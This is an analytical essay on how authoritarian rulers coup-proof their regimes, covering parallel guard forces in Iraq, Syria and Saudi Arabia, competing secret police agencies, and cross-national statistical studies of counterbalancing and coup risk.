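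After the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam responded by forming a new presidential unit that became known as the Special Republican Guard. It protected the core of the regime from all other forces, including the ordinary Republican Guard. By 1998 it had four brigades, compared with six divisions in the Republican Guard and eighteen in the army.

The new Special Republican Guard was also too large to recruit entirely from the al-Bu Nasir, Saddam's tribe. Four brigades of 3,000 men, a plausible size, would need a community of about 86,000 people, several times the size of the tribe. Saddam took the men from battalions of the surviving Republican Guard divisions and reshuffled them for reliability. He may have chosen well, but many of them had served alongside the men they were now supposed to watch. A grievance that spread through the Republican Guard could easily have reached the Special Republican Guard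 too, so Saddam could not count on one force to stay loyal if the other turned against him.

These arrangements came closest to being tested in March 1991, after Iraq's defeat in Kuwait. Regular army soldiers rebelled near Basra, and the revolt reached Karbala, just south of Baghdad, in six days. Baghdad stayed quiet. In January, the American-led coalition had estimated that two to four Republican Guard brigades were in the Baghdad area, along with a mechanised infantry division that was still forming. Coalition aircraft do not appear to have attacked these units.

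Quinlivan thinks these units helped save Saddam but gives other reasons too: the police stayed at their posts, the government controlled the food supply, and much of Baghdad's middle class depended on the state for its living. The Guard also faced a popular uprising joined by broken army units, which is a different threat from a sudden coup by a few intact brigades.

The occupation authority dissolved the Republican Guard together with the army in 2003, after the United States and its allies invaded Iraq. Armed groups outside the regular army still operate in the country. Ynet's *In response to oil blockade* reports that in the summer of 2026 Saudi Arabia struck Shiite militias there after attacks from Iraqi territory on its oil transport. But the existence of militias does not mean that an Iraqi leader has a loyal force near his palace, as Saddam did.

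### Syria's rival guards

Asad had a narrow circle of trusted officers before he built up his guards. The French colonial administration had recruited from Syria's minorities, and after independence officers from different communities plotted against one another for twenty years. Kurdish officers lost power after a coup in 1954, Sunni officers after another in 1963, and Druze officers after their own coup attempt failed. The last prominent Isma'ili officer killed himself in 1969. When Asad took sole power in November 1970, he and his fellow Alawites held nearly all the important posts.

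He then relied on four forces around Damascus:

- The Defence Companies began as guards for airfields and government buildings, under Asad's brother Rifaat. By 1982 they had three armoured brigades and one mechanised brigade.
- The Special Forces, under General Ali Haydar, grew into a parallel force in their own right.
- The Republican Guard was stationed beside the capital and was among the first units to get new tanks.
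- The 3rd Armoured Division belonged to the regular army, but Asad chose its leaders for their attachment to him. It became known as the "anti-coup" division.

Saddam placed his newest guard between himself and the older one, while Asad kept his forces side by side, each under a commander with his own tie to the president. No commander could be sure of the others, and if one turned against Asad, the rest could block him, as they did in 1984 when Rifaat tried to succeed his sick brother. Asad later reduced the core of the Defence Companies to an ordinary division on regular army pay. Some of the men, probably reliable Alawites, moved to the Special Forces and the Republican Guard.

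A ruler who uses this system has to keep the forces roughly in balance. In early 1984 the Defence Companies were the largest force in Damascus, so Asad had to bring in the Special Forces and parts of the 3rd Division to match them. He also had to be well enough to direct the response. Parallel forces that answer personally to one man are least reliable when he is ill or dying, because his relatives then have the most reason to compete.

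Asad died in 2000, and his son Bashar ruled until December 2024, when the army collapsed before a rebel advance. Yemeni sources quoted in Lidovky.cz's *Sýrie pomůže Saúdům a Jemenu v boji proti Húsíům, vyšle tisíce vojáků* (2026) say that the new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, agreed to send 3,000 troops to Saudi Arabia, the first part of a planned 10,000. This suggests he feels able to spare them, but reveals little about how he protects himself in Damascus.

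### Saudi Arabia's tribal army

The Saudi National Guard is older than the army it balances. Ibn Saud, the founder of the kingdom, conquered Arabia with tribal warriors. Some of them, the Ikhwan (Brethren), rebelled in 1929 when he tried to stop their cross-border raids. The tribes that stayed loyal still supplied the Guard with men seventy years later. The regular army recruited heavily from the Hejaz, the western region he had conquered.

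The regime also used distance to protect itself from the army. In the 1970s it decided to move the army to expensive new military cities along the borders and invasion routes. It placed Guard units at Hufuf to protect the eastern oil installations, and put most of the other large Guard units in the tribal areas around the capital. Guard garrisons at Riyadh, Jeddah and Ha'il stood between the capital and the army. A rebellious army brigade would have had to cross hundreds of kilometres of desert, in full view, before it met serious resistance.

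The Saudi National Guard was valuable partly because it channeled money to the tribes. According to Quinlivan, the payments let them remain on their traditional land, both as families and as military units. The payments also gave tribesmen who might never fight for the king a reason to want the arrangement to continue.

For almost half a century, two princes shared control of Saudi Arabia's armed forces. Abdullah took command of the National Guard in 1962, the same year his half-brother Sultan took over the defence ministry, according to The National's *King Abdullah puts son in charge of national guard*. The Guard therefore protected the royal family from the army and one branch of the family from another. *King Abdullah and the Saudi Arabian National Guard*, the first comprehensive history of the force, describes it as the main means by which Abdullah became king in 2005, despite weak family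 ties that made his rise unlikely.

Abdullah gave the Guard to his son Mutaib in 2010 and made it a ministry in May 2013 (Arab News, *Prince Miteb appointed Minister of National Guard*, 2013). Brookings, an American research institute, estimated that the Guard then had more than 100,000 members and judged it larger and better led than the army. Other estimates were as low as 60,000.

### The Saudi Guard since 2017

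After Abdullah died in 2015, his successor, King Salman, began concentrating power in the hands of his son, Mohammed bin Salman. On 4 November 2017 the king dismissed Mutaib as Minister of the National Guard and appointed Prince Khalid bin Ayyaf instead, according to Al Arabiya's *King Salman issues Royal Orders relieves Minister of the National Guard* (2017). Al-Monitor (2017) interpreted this as the removal of a powerful potential rival to the crown prince. The authorities detained Mutaib that month along with many other princes and businessmen, and he reportedly had to pay the state a billion dollars.

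Steinberg (2026) argues in *A Fourth Saudi State* that once the crown prince controlled the defence, interior and Guard ministries, he and his father no longer had to fear that a rival prince would use one of them for a coup. This ended the balance between branches of the family, but the army and the Guard still balance each other because they have separate officers, bases and recruits. Army officers plotting a coup would still have to consider how the Guard would respond, although the crown prince would not if he plotted one himself.

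Some observers expected the crown prince to merge the National Guard with the regular armed forces. The Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi, in *Saudi Arabia's armed forces*, predicted that the Guard would be reorganised much as the interior ministry had just been, when it lost the main security services. The NATO Defense College Foundation (2017) thought the crown prince might put the Guard under his direct control as defence minister.

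Partrick (2018), in *Saudi Defense and Security Reform*, pointed out that November 2017 would have been the ideal moment to absorb the Guard, yet it stayed separate, and its top officers and even Mutaib's civilian administrator kept their jobs. He gave two likely reasons. A separate Guard would be useful if someone inside the regime threatened the crown prince, and a privileged tribal force with some remaining loyalty to Abdullah's family might react badly if the crown prince pushed it too far. On this account, both the protection the Guard offered and the danger it posed were reasons to leave it alone.

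The Ministry of National Guard has survived the upheaval. Prince Abdullah bin Bandar became its minister in December 2018, according to MNG-HA (2018), the Guard's health service. He was still in office in February 2026, when he toured a defence exhibition in Riyadh (Almowaten, *معرض الدفاع العالمي 2026.. وزير الحرس الوطني يزور جناح الوزارة*, 2026). A royal decree that August kept the existing cabinet in place, according to Soomro's *Saudi Arabia King orders cabinet reshuffle* (2026). The Saudi balance has lasted another half-century since Janowitz called it fragile and probably transitional in the 1970s.

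The Guard's work has changed more than its status. A 2010 deal with the United States gave it 36 Apache attack helicopters, 36 lighter armed helicopters and 72 Black Hawks, among other equipment. *Saudi National Guard Prepping for New Deployment to Yemen Border* (McLeary, 2017) described plans to send the first of its helicopter units to the southern border, where the kingdom was fighting the Houthi movement. According to Erem News' *لماذا زجت السعودية بقوات مدرعة جديدة على حدودها مع اليمن؟* (2019), a mechanised brigade began moving in January 2019 from al-Ahsa, the district around Hufuf, to Najran on the Yemeni border to relieve another Guard brigade.

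The old division of labour, with the army on the border and the Guard inside the country, had therefore partly broken down. Saddam's Guard had also gone from the capital to the front, but the Saudis rotated brigades instead of multiplying the size of theirs. This made it easier to keep recruiting from the same tribes.

In *Saudi Arabia's Elusive Defense Reform*, Partrick (2019) doubted that the Guard could still protect the regime, noting that it had no tanks and had done little better in Yemen than the army. Quinlivan's requirements partly support him, because the army does have tanks and its officers would take that into account. But the Guard's Apache helicopters are designed to destroy tanks, and the Guard would only have to delay a column long enough for other officers to see that the coup was not succeeding. Without tanks the Guard would probably lose a civil war, but Quinlivan's requirements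 do not include winning one.

Partrick saw the state security agency taking over as the crown prince's palace guard. The king created the agency in 2017, and it reports to the royal court and has its own special forces. If Partrick is right, the Saudi case has begun to resemble Iraq's, where the ruler built a new force closer to himself once he could no longer rely fully on the old one. But the agency's light special forces do not yet amount to a parallel force, and Partrick was describing a trend in its third year.

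The king has not merged the commands despite renewed war, as far as the published orders show. Asharq Al-Awsat's *From Air Force Commander to Chief of Staff* (2026) reports that in November 2026, on the defence minister's recommendation, he also put the chief of the general staff in charge of the Joint Forces. The defence ministry's joint command did not include the Guard in 2019.

The National's *Houthi threat and Iran war reshape Saudi Arabia's security priorities* (2026) reports that Saudi Arabia has accepted Egyptian personnel, French air defences and British fighters to counter Houthi missiles and drones. This is poor evidence that Riyadh prefers foreign troops for fear of a coup, because a Saudi source told The National that it mainly wanted equipment, and a larger Saudi infantry would not shoot down missiles. The crown prince might well have that preference, however, since Partrick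 wrote in 2018 that he feared a coup if he had too many soldiers under arms.

### What three surviving regimes cannot show

Quinlivan chose three regimes that had survived. If sixty rulers came to power, half of them built parallel forces, and each had an even chance of a long reign either way, about fifteen of the thirty with parallel forces would reign for a long time. Anyone who studied three of those fifteen would find a parallel force and a long reign in every case, even though the forces had made no difference.

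To rule this out, a researcher would also have to study rulers who fell despite having parallel forces and rulers who survived without them. Niger's President Bazoum had a separate, well-equipped guard in his capital, and its commander deposed him. If Quinlivan had been able to include Niger, his four cases would have looked like much weaker evidence that parallel forces protect rulers.

His argument from the regimes' survival is also weaker now, because two of the three have since fallen. But foreign armies overthrew Saddam and rebels overthrew Bashar al-Asad, so the narrower claim that these regimes were well protected against coups by their own officers has held up better.

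Comparing Syria before and after 1970 gives stronger evidence than comparing three regimes that all avoided successful coups. Syria had fifteen successful coups in the two decades before Asad took power in 1970 and none in the 54 years that his family ruled. At the earlier rate, it would have had nearly forty more. Luck cannot plausibly explain a change that large, but parallel forces are only one possible cause, and their effect cannot be separated from that of the others. By 1970 one faction had already driven its rivals out of the officer corps, and Asad then combined the new guards with purges, patronage and several competing security services.

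## Security agencies that watch one another

A guard force near the palace is of little use if nobody warns the ruler in time, so he also needs people who look for plots. In the early 1970s Iraq's Baath Party left this work largely to its security chief, Nazim Kzar. On 30 June 1973 Kzar's men waited at Baghdad airport to kill President Ahmad Hasan al-Bakr when he returned from a trip abroad, while Kzar took the defence and interior ministers hostage. But the president's plane was hours late and the plot failed. Kzar fled towards the Iranian border, and the regime soon caught and executed him.

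Kzar organised the plot poorly and had little political support. Quinlivan thinks he nearly succeeded anyway because he was the regime's only security chief. Kzar ran the security service that a plotting army officer would have had to hide from, and he controlled much of what the president heard about everyone else.

### Many sellers and one buyer

An army endangers a ruler by acting against him, but a security service can endanger him just by failing to look for other people's plots. The ruler therefore needs his security services to be hard-working as well as loyal, and he can't easily tell whether they are, because he doesn't know what they have failed to report.

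After 1973 the Iraqi regime created more security agencies, gave them overlapping jobs and kept reshuffling them. Quinlivan compares the result to a market with many sellers of security and one buyer, the ruler. An agency that misses a conspiracy, or keeps quiet about one, has to worry that a competitor will report it and take its place in the ruler's favour, so the ruler does not have to accept whatever a single agency gives him.

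Two agencies can check each other only if their charters overlap enough for both to investigate the same people. Each must also report directly to the ruler, or one chief could suppress another's report. And they need agents inside the organisations they watch. Iraq's Military Security Service, which was independent of the other agencies, had about 5,000 members, enough to place agents in every army formation and at every level of command. The agencies also recruited informers among supposedly loyal groups, because those groups were in the best position to carry out a coup.

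Quinlivan adds that services that have tortured and killed for a ruler cannot safely change sides. When Kurdish rebels captured an Iraqi prison in 1991, none of the 300 secret policemen and guards defending it survived. Men who expect this treatment have good reason to fight a popular uprising to the end, but less reason to resist a coup from inside the regime, because the new ruler would probably need a secret police too. Kzar, for example, plotted even though he was responsible for many deaths.

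### Syria's agencies

Quinlivan reproduces a list of Syrian agencies that the human rights organisation Middle East Watch published in 1991.

| Agency | Character | Branches listed |
|---|---|---|
| General Intelligence | Civilian | Internal; external security; counterespionage |
| Political Security | Civilian | Political parties; students; surveillance and pursuit; city |
| Baath Party's Bureau of National Security | Civilian | None |
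| Military Intelligence | Military | Palestine; commando police; interrogation; Lebanon |
| Air Force Intelligence | Military | None |
| Military Police | Military | None |
| Military Security | Military | None |
| Special Forces | Parallel force | None |
| Presidential Guard | Parallel force | Presidential security |

General Intelligence, Military Intelligence and Air Force Intelligence could each work both at home and abroad, although their names suggest a clear division of labour. Air Force Intelligence, for instance, was not confined to the air force.

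A head of Military Intelligence who wanted to do what Kzar did would have had to worry about eight other organisations. If he approached politicians, the party's bureau or Political Security might hear of it, and if he approached officers, Air Force Intelligence might. Any of these organisations might also have had an informer in his own office. Hafez al-Asad usually telephoned his subordinates himself, but he let perhaps three or four security chiefs call him. They could have reported the plot to him directly, and each would have gained from a rival's disgrace.

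Extra agencies help less if they all miss the same threats. In Saudi Arabia the interior ministry, the National Guard and the religious police all had a part in internal security. Quinlivan thought the religious police were better at suppressing secular tendencies than at suppressing the religious zealots who had led movements against the monarchy.

### Two ways to build a secret police

In *Dictators and their Secret Police* (2016), Sheena Greitens argues that these arrangements make ordinary people less safe and leave the ruler badly informed about the population. She compares security services on two dimensions. Fragmentation is how far a ruler divides the work among competing organisations that nobody coordinates. Social exclusivity is how narrow a section of society he recruits from. He usually chooses his own family, tribe or region, but he can also choose outsiders who could never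 rule in his place, which is why Stalin promoted members of small minorities.

A ruler who fears a coup needs fragmented and exclusive security agencies, because rival agencies staffed from his own circle are less likely to conspire against him. Guarding against a popular uprising requires unified and inclusive agencies, since the police must coordinate across cities and hear what people in every community are saying. Greitens concludes that a ruler cannot have the best defence against both, and that he designs his agencies for whichever threat seems worse when he takes power.

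Most authoritarian rulers have reason to guard against coups before other threats. Greitens's doctoral thesis, *Coercive Institutions and State Violence Under Authoritarianism* (2013), cites Milan Svolik's study of 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 68 percent of them, popular uprisings 11 percent and foreign intervention 5 percent.

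Setting security agencies against one another is hard to reverse. The agencies will scheme for advantage, and the ruler will take this as proof of their ambition and divide them further.

Greitens argues that exclusive and fragmented security services affect violence through information and incentives. An agency with good sources can find the organiser of a protest and arrest him quietly the night before, while one without them may arrest the whole neighbourhood or shoot at the crowd the next day. Exclusive services have more trouble collecting information because their officers are strangers to most of the people they police, and fragmented services have more trouble combining what they collect.

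Agencies that compete for the ruler's favour have an incentive to make arrests, which are easy to count and show him. Such competition also occurs in democracies. In 2007 the *Los Angeles Times* revealed that the county sheriff's department had been running contests to see which station could arrest the most people in 24 hours. Excluding a group from the security forces removes a restraint on violence against it, since it is easier to hurt strangers than neighbours. Greitens cites Leonardo Arriola's finding that Oromo protests in Ethiopia were more likely to turn violent when protesters faced multiethnic federal police than when they faced local Oromo police.

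Syria in 2011 fits the argument, because the agencies that had guarded the Asads against coups for four decades helped provoke a mass uprising that hardly anyone had foreseen. It began partly because security men in the southern town of Dara'a brutally mistreated several teenagers over fairly mild graffiti.

Greitens also shows how thinly most secret police forces cover the population:

| Regime | People per member of the security services |
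|---|---|
| Chad under Hissène Habré | 10,000 |
| Soviet Union | 5,830 |
| Iraq under Saddam Hussein | 5,090 |
| Nazi Germany (Gestapo, about 1940) | 2,000 |
| Philippines under Ferdinand Marcos, 1980s | 1,120 |
| East Germany, officers only | 166 |
| Taiwan | 132 |
| North Korea, without informants | 124 |

Counting informants lowers the figures to 67 for East Germany and 40 for North Korea. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, was therefore very unusual, although many people think of it as typical.

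These ratios are rough, and Greitens warns that they do not directly measure how far an agency reaches into society, because many employees sit at desks or guard buildings. The Iraqi figure also looks too high. Iraq had about 22 million people in the late 1990s, so Quinlivan's 5,000 men in the Military Security Service would alone make one for every 4,400 people. The ratio probably leaves out whole agencies, which is easy to do because the regime had so many.

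### Taiwan, the Philippines and South Korea

Greitens tests her argument mainly on three anti-communist allies of the United States. She chose them because they faced similar pressures from abroad and growing popular opposition at home but had very different records of violence.

Her clearest before-and-after comparison is Taiwan. Chiang Kai-shek had built his security services in mainland China to deal with warlords and rival commanders, so they were fragmented and exclusive when they took over the island in 1945. After the Communists drove him from the mainland in 1949, he decided he had lost it partly by neglecting the population. He reorganised the services in the early 1950s, and by 1955 they had a National Security Bureau to coordinate them and many more sources in Taiwanese society.

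State violence then fell sharply. The authorities reportedly arrested 23,000 people in the first eight months of 1950, or about 2,900 a month. The provincial police commissioner reported 1,345 arrests for the first ten months of 1964, or about 135 a month. The two counts may not cover the same offences, but other records show a similar decline. Martial law lasted from 1947 to 1987, and three-quarters of the documented political cases had occurred by 1960.

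Greitens also corrects the totals for arrests and executions. Western scholars often repeated an estimate that 90,000 people were arrested between 1949 and 1955 and more than half of them executed. Military court records suggest about 10,000 trials and 2,000 to 3,000 death sentences for the whole period of martial law.

As killings declined in Taiwan, surveillance largely replaced violence, and the country remained unfree. It had more security personnel per head than East Germany had officers per head. The reorganisation is not the only possible cause of the decline in violence. The civil war had removed many of Chiang's rivals, and the mass arrests of the early 1950s may have left fewer opponents to arrest. Greitens replies that the number and size of protests do not predict violence well in her cases. This is evidence against the idea that regimes simply use more violence when they feel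 more threatened, but it does not rule out a fall in hidden opposition.

In the Philippines, violence rose throughout Marcos's rule. He had at least five security organisations and no body to coordinate them, and his bounties and rewards encouraged their members to use more force. The security services also shrank relative to the population, from one member for every 492 people in 1976 to one for every 1,120 in the 1980s, so the regime became less able to gather information as it became more violent.

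South Korea is harder to interpret because violence there rose and fell and differed between regions. Greitens lists four uncoordinated agencies under Park Chung Hee, including the Korean Central Intelligence Agency (KCIA), the Army Security Command and the Presidential Security Service. Their rivalry did not protect Park. In October 1979 the head of the KCIA shot him dead at dinner, along with the head of the Presidential Security Service, whom he hated. Chun Doo Hwan, head of the Army Security Command, led the investigation and used his position to seize control of the army that December.

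Chun then put his own agency in charge of coordination, which should have reduced the violence. Yet in May 1980 his troops killed well over a hundred people in the south-western city of Gwangju. He was still consolidating power and had filled key posts with men from his own region, Kyongsang, in the south-east. The killings therefore fit Greitens's point about exclusivity better than her point about fragmentation.

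One of her critics, the political scientist Risa Brooks, points out in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 26*, by Feaver, Brooks and colleagues (2019), that rulers can prevent coups without dividing their security services. Hosni Mubarak of Egypt relied on a bargain with the army for three decades, and some communist governments in Eastern Europe relied on close party supervision of a unified apparatus. Brooks also sees a danger of circular reasoning. If a unified system prevents coups, the ruler will not seem worried about them, and a researcher may conclude that he chose the system because he wasn't worried.

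In the same roundtable, Joseph Wright objects that Greitens treats the ruler as if he designed his security agencies alone, when those agencies can see what he is doing and respond. A security chief who learns that the president is creating a competing agency may move against him before it is ready. Wright also notes that nearly all of her cases later became democracies peacefully, which most dictatorships since 1945 have not done. Her three main cases support her account of how agencies lose information, but they are too few and too similar to show how often this happens elsewhere.

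### Who joins the secret police

An agency's reports also depend on who writes them, and some rulers choose agency staff for their origins. According to Greitens, Habré staffed Chad's Documentation and Security Directorate entirely from his own ethnic group, the Gorane. In Iraq, Quinlivan writes, high pay and fast promotion attracted ambitious and ruthless men to the agencies, but the agencies also sheltered the sons of leaders who did not want them at the front.

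Adam Scharpf and Christian Gläßel (2020), in *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, found another route into the secret police. They studied Battalion 601, the intelligence unit at the centre of the Argentine army's secret police work during the repression of the 1970s and early 1980s. They used personnel records to trace the careers of all 4,287 officers who served between 1975 and 1983, and compared those who joined the battalion with everyone else who could have been recruited. They measured ability mainly by how well each officer had done in his class at the military academy.

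Argentine army officers who graduated near the bottom of their class were more likely to join the secret police. The army promoted its better graduates and eventually discharged many of the others, so these officers had little future in an ordinary regiment. Secret police work was unpleasant, but it offered them a way to save their careers.

Scharpf and Gläßel had data on the whole pool of officers, so they could compare those who joined the battalion with those who did not. However, they could not assign officers to it at random, and a poor cadet may still be good at running informers. Their explanation differs from Egorov and Sonin's, in which the ruler deliberately picks mediocre servants because they are safer. In Argentina, career pressure could produce much the same result without such a plan. Officers who owe their careers to the secret police also have little reason to tell their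 superiors that it is failing.

### How information gets lost

Suppose a police officer in a provincial town learns that the local garrison has not been paid and is close to mutiny. In a fragmented system, his report can go wrong at several points before it reaches the ruler.

1. The police keep it to themselves, because army intelligence might take the credit for it.
2. Army intelligence sends its own men to find out the same thing. Other agents who could have helped are busy watching the police.
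3. Each service uses what it finds against the other. The police report that the garrison commander is disloyal, and army intelligence reports that the police are stirring up his men.
4. Senior officials on both sides have already told the palace that the province is calm. They leave the mutiny out of their summaries, since admitting it would give their rivals an opening.

There is evidence for several of these steps. Greitens, drawing on Pablo Policzer's research, reports that in Chile after the 1973 coup, the branches of the armed forces competed and coordinated their intelligence haphazardly. At first, the regime collected no information on the people its own men had killed or made to disappear. In Ethiopia, according to the Polish journalist Ryszard Kapuściński, rivalry between the police and the army kept officials from telling Emperor Haile Selassie about unrest in provincial garrisons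 until it became a revolt. Historians treat Kapuściński's book with caution because he relied on anonymous courtiers and took considerable literary liberties.

Only the first three steps need rival agencies. Officials can be too afraid to give a ruler bad news even when he has just one agency, and democracies with several agencies also fail to share information, as the FBI and the CIA did before the attacks of September 2001. Anyone who blames rivalry for an intelligence failure therefore has to show that the agencies would have done better without it.

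### Russian intelligence before the 2022 invasion

Russia has three main intelligence services: the FSB, which handles domestic security and much of the work in former Soviet states; the SVR, which handles foreign intelligence; and the GRU, which belongs to the military. All three had worked on Ukraine before Russia's 2022 invasion. In *Putin's Hydra* (2016), the Russia specialist Mark Galeotti described them as competitors with overlapping tasks that had learned to tell Vladimir Putin what he wanted to hear.

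The most detailed account of what went wrong is Greg Miller and Catherine Belton's *Russia's spies misread Ukraine and misled Kremlin as war loomed*, published in the *Washington Post* in August 2022. They report that the FSB's Ukraine unit grew from about 30 officers in 2019 to as many as 160 before the war. The unit led the Kremlin to expect the Ukrainian government to collapse quickly, and its officers were so confident that they arranged accommodation in Kyiv in advance. Yet polls conducted for the FSB had suggested that Ukrainians would resist. Much of this evidence came from Ukrainian and Western security officials, who had an interest in making the FSB look foolish, but the invasion plan also shows that Moscow expected little resistance.

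The polls suggest that the main problem was that the warning was weakened on its way from the pollsters to the president, rather than a lack of information. Rivalry could explain this if the SVR or the GRU had made a better forecast and the FSB had blocked it, but there is no public evidence of this. Competition may also have encouraged each service to promise more than the others, though this is hard to document.

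The evidence for fear is stronger. On 21 February 2022, three days before the invasion, Putin questioned his security council on television about recognising two breakaway regions of Ukraine. Sergei Naryshkin, the head of the SVR, suggested giving the West a last chance to negotiate. When Putin pressed him to speak plainly, Naryshkin stammered and supported recognition. After the head of a major service had backed down from a mild reservation, his subordinates had little reason to put serious objections in writing.

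Putin's opinions probably made matters worse. In July 2021 he had published a long essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, so every analyst knew which conclusion would please him. Many officials who might have objected also did not know that a full invasion was coming, because the plan was secret.

Part of the mistake was that Ukraine's resistance was hard to predict. The head of the American Defense Intelligence Agency was under no pressure to please Putin, but he also doubted the Ukrainians' will to fight, and he told senators in March 2022 that he had been wrong. Russia's competing services failed to correct one another because they all wanted to please Putin. Their rivalry therefore looks like a contributing cause at most, behind fear, Putin's known opinions and the difficulty of the prediction.

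### When rival reports help the ruler

Competition between security agencies can also reveal when one of them is lying. Greitens accepts that a ruler who makes his agencies report on one another learns more about threats from the elite.

Suppose that a ruler thinks a neighbouring country is as likely to resist an invasion as to collapse, and that each of his agencies judges such questions correctly four times in five. If two honest agencies working independently both predict collapse, the probability of collapse is 94 percent. But suppose the agencies know that the ruler wants to hear that the neighbour will collapse, and one that expects resistance predicts collapse anyway half the time. Two predictions of collapse then make it only 69 percent likely, and three make it 77 percent likely. The ruler would have learned more from one honest agency, whose prediction would make collapse 80 percent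 likely. He may not realise this, and may find the agreement of three agencies very convincing.

The second agency still makes a warning more likely. If the neighbour is going to resist, a single flattering agency warns the ruler 40 percent of the time, while at least one of two does so 64 percent of the time. The warning is also informative, since no agency in this example predicts resistance just to please him. When one agency predicts resistance and the other predicts collapse, resistance is 73 percent likely. These benefits depend on the agencies deciding separately whether to speak up. If both fall silent whenever the ruler makes his wishes clear, the second adds no warning.

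Reports from rival agencies should be most useful against plots within the regime. An agency that catches a competitor's chief meeting army commanders in secret can expect a reward, and the ruler can check the story by questioning people or searching their houses. Such reports should help least with questions such as whether a foreign army will fight, because an agency that gives an unwelcome answer may suffer for it at once, and events can prove it right only after the war has begun.

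The ruler gets biased information even about plots. He wants to hear about conspiracies, so agencies have reason to invent them, and he learns little from a rival's denial because a guilty man would deny it too. A frightened ruler may accept this because he would rather lose an innocent officer than miss a plot that could kill him. These officers may include some of the best in his army, because talented commanders are the easiest to accuse of ambition.

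## Do parallel forces prevent coups? The cross-national statistics

Syria's coups stopped after Hafez al-Asad built up his guards, but he changed so much else at the same time that nobody can tell how much the guards contributed. Political scientists have tried to get around this problem by comparing many countries over several decades to see whether rulers who divide their forces face fewer coup attempts, and whether those attempts fail more often. Their answers differ, partly because they measure divided forces in different ways.

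### Measuring how divided the forces are

Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt adapted a formula that other political scientists use to count the effective number of parties in a parliament. As Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster explain in *Counterbalancing, Spatial Dependence, and Peer-Group Effects*, they list every military or paramilitary organisation in a country that could fight on the ground. They then work out each one's share, s, of the total personnel, counting regulars and active reserves. The effective number of ground forces is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares:

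N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

A country with a single army scores 1, and a country with two equal forces scores 2. If three forces have 60, 30 and 10 percent of the men, the score is 1 / (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01), or 2.17 rather than 3, because the smallest force adds little. In the data Böhmelt, Escribà-Folch and Pilster used for *Pitfalls of Professionalism?*, the average score is 1.65 and the highest is 4.58.

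Quinlivan's unit counts for 1998 give rough scores for his three regimes. If every brigade had the same number of men and every division contained three brigades, Saudi Arabia would score 1.99, Iraq 1.87 and Syria 1.46. Syria comes last even though Asad kept several guard forces around Damascus, because the formula ignores where a force is stationed. Beside an army of 100,000, a guard of 5,000 men that might be able to hold the palace raises the score only from 1 to 1.10, while a border force of 50,000 that might be days away when a coup begins raises it to 1.8.

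Erica De Bruin, a political scientist at Hamilton College, counts counterweights instead. *Mapping Coercive Institutions* (De Bruin 2021) presents her dataset, which covers 375 security forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010 and records how each is commanded, staffed, equipped and deployed. She compiled it from more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, media stories and other sources (De Bruin 2021, *6+1 Questions*). Hwalmin Jin (2024) uses her data in *Coup-proofing: Latent Concept and Measurement* to identify military units outside the regular chain of command and within 60 miles of the capital.

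This approach comes closer to Quinlivan's idea of a force that stands between the army and the palace, but a simple count gives a guard of a few hundred men the same weight as Saddam's six Republican Guard divisions. The effective number relies on a yearbook called *The Military Balance*, and Jin notes that other scholars have questioned how consistent and accurate its figures on such forces are.

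### Do divided forces deter coup attempts?

Aaron Belkin and Evan Schofer published one of the first large comparisons in a 2003 article, which later scholars cite for two different claims. Böhmelt, Escribà-Folch and Pilster list it among the studies that find less coup risk where rulers counterbalance, while Jin lists it among those that find rulers take more precautions when the risk is high. Both claims could be true, and if they are, a simple comparison of countries with and without parallel forces will be misleading.

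Jonathan Powell, who helped compile the standard coup dataset, studied coup attempts and their outcomes worldwide from 1961 to 2000 in *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012). He used a selection model, which estimates whether an attempt happens and whether it succeeds as two linked steps. The model links the steps because plotters choose when to act, so attempted coups are not a random sample of the coups they might have attempted.

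Powell concluded that counterbalancing and generous military funding both deter coup attempts, but he expected a well-funded army to be more likely to succeed if it turned on the ruler. He also found that the characteristics of the military influenced coups far more than the economy did.

The result for counterbalancing, however, depends on how it is measured. According to Jin, Powell found no significant relationship between the effective number of ground forces and either coup attempts or their outcomes. Powell did find that countries with any paramilitary forces had fewer attempts, and that a smaller share of those attempts succeeded. This suggests that a ruler gains something from having an armed force outside the army, but not necessarily from dividing his men among more organisations.

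Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, argued that the effective number of forces does affect the risk of a coup. They expected the risk to fall until a country has about two equally strong forces, and then to rise. One possible explanation for the rise is that each of five small forces may leave the fighting to the others, whereas two equal forces can each seriously obstruct the other. Data for 1975 to 1999 supported this pattern for coup attempts but not for their outcomes.

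Böhmelt, Escribà-Folch and Pilster later found that the curve is shallow, using data on 3,015 country-years (one country in one year) between 1970 and 2004. In their model, the logarithm of the odds of a coup attempt changes by −1.349 × N + 0.376 × N², which is lowest when N is about 1.8. Moving from a single army to that point would reduce the odds by about 21 percent.

At least one coup attempt occurred in 4.8 percent of country-years between 1950 and 2004. Starting from that figure, the annual risk would fall to about 3.8 percent at the score where it is lowest and rise to 6.4 percent with three equal forces. A ruler with a score above 2.6 would face a higher risk than one with a single army.

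These estimates are uncertain, because both coefficients are significant only at the 10 percent level and their 95 percent confidence intervals include zero. Two of the three scholars also estimated the original curve, using the same measure, so these results do not independently confirm it.

Even if the curve is right, it cannot explain what happened in Syria. Scores between 1.46 and 1.99 would reduce the odds of an attempt by about a fifth, whereas Syria went from repeated successful coups in the two decades before 1970 to none in the next 54 years. Either the measure misses most of what made Asad's guards effective, or his other precautions account for most of the change.

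### Who attempts coups, and when

In *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, Albrecht doubts that coup-proofing makes officers less inclined to attempt a coup. He collected data on coups in the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013 and found that they became less frequent over time. But rulers also stayed in office longer, and the risk that a ruler would fall to a coup at some point in his tenure stayed constant, even in regimes that had taken many precautions.

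Albrecht reconciles these findings by looking at when coups happen. Plotters tend to strike just after a change of ruler, or when a ruler has been in office so long that he looks like a lame duck. A successful coup brings in a new and vulnerable ruler, which invites another attempt. Coup-proofing can end such a run of coups and keep the ruler in office longer, but it doesn't make him safe. If his chance of falling to a coup were 3 percent every year, for example, it would be 26 percent over ten years and 60 percent over thirty.

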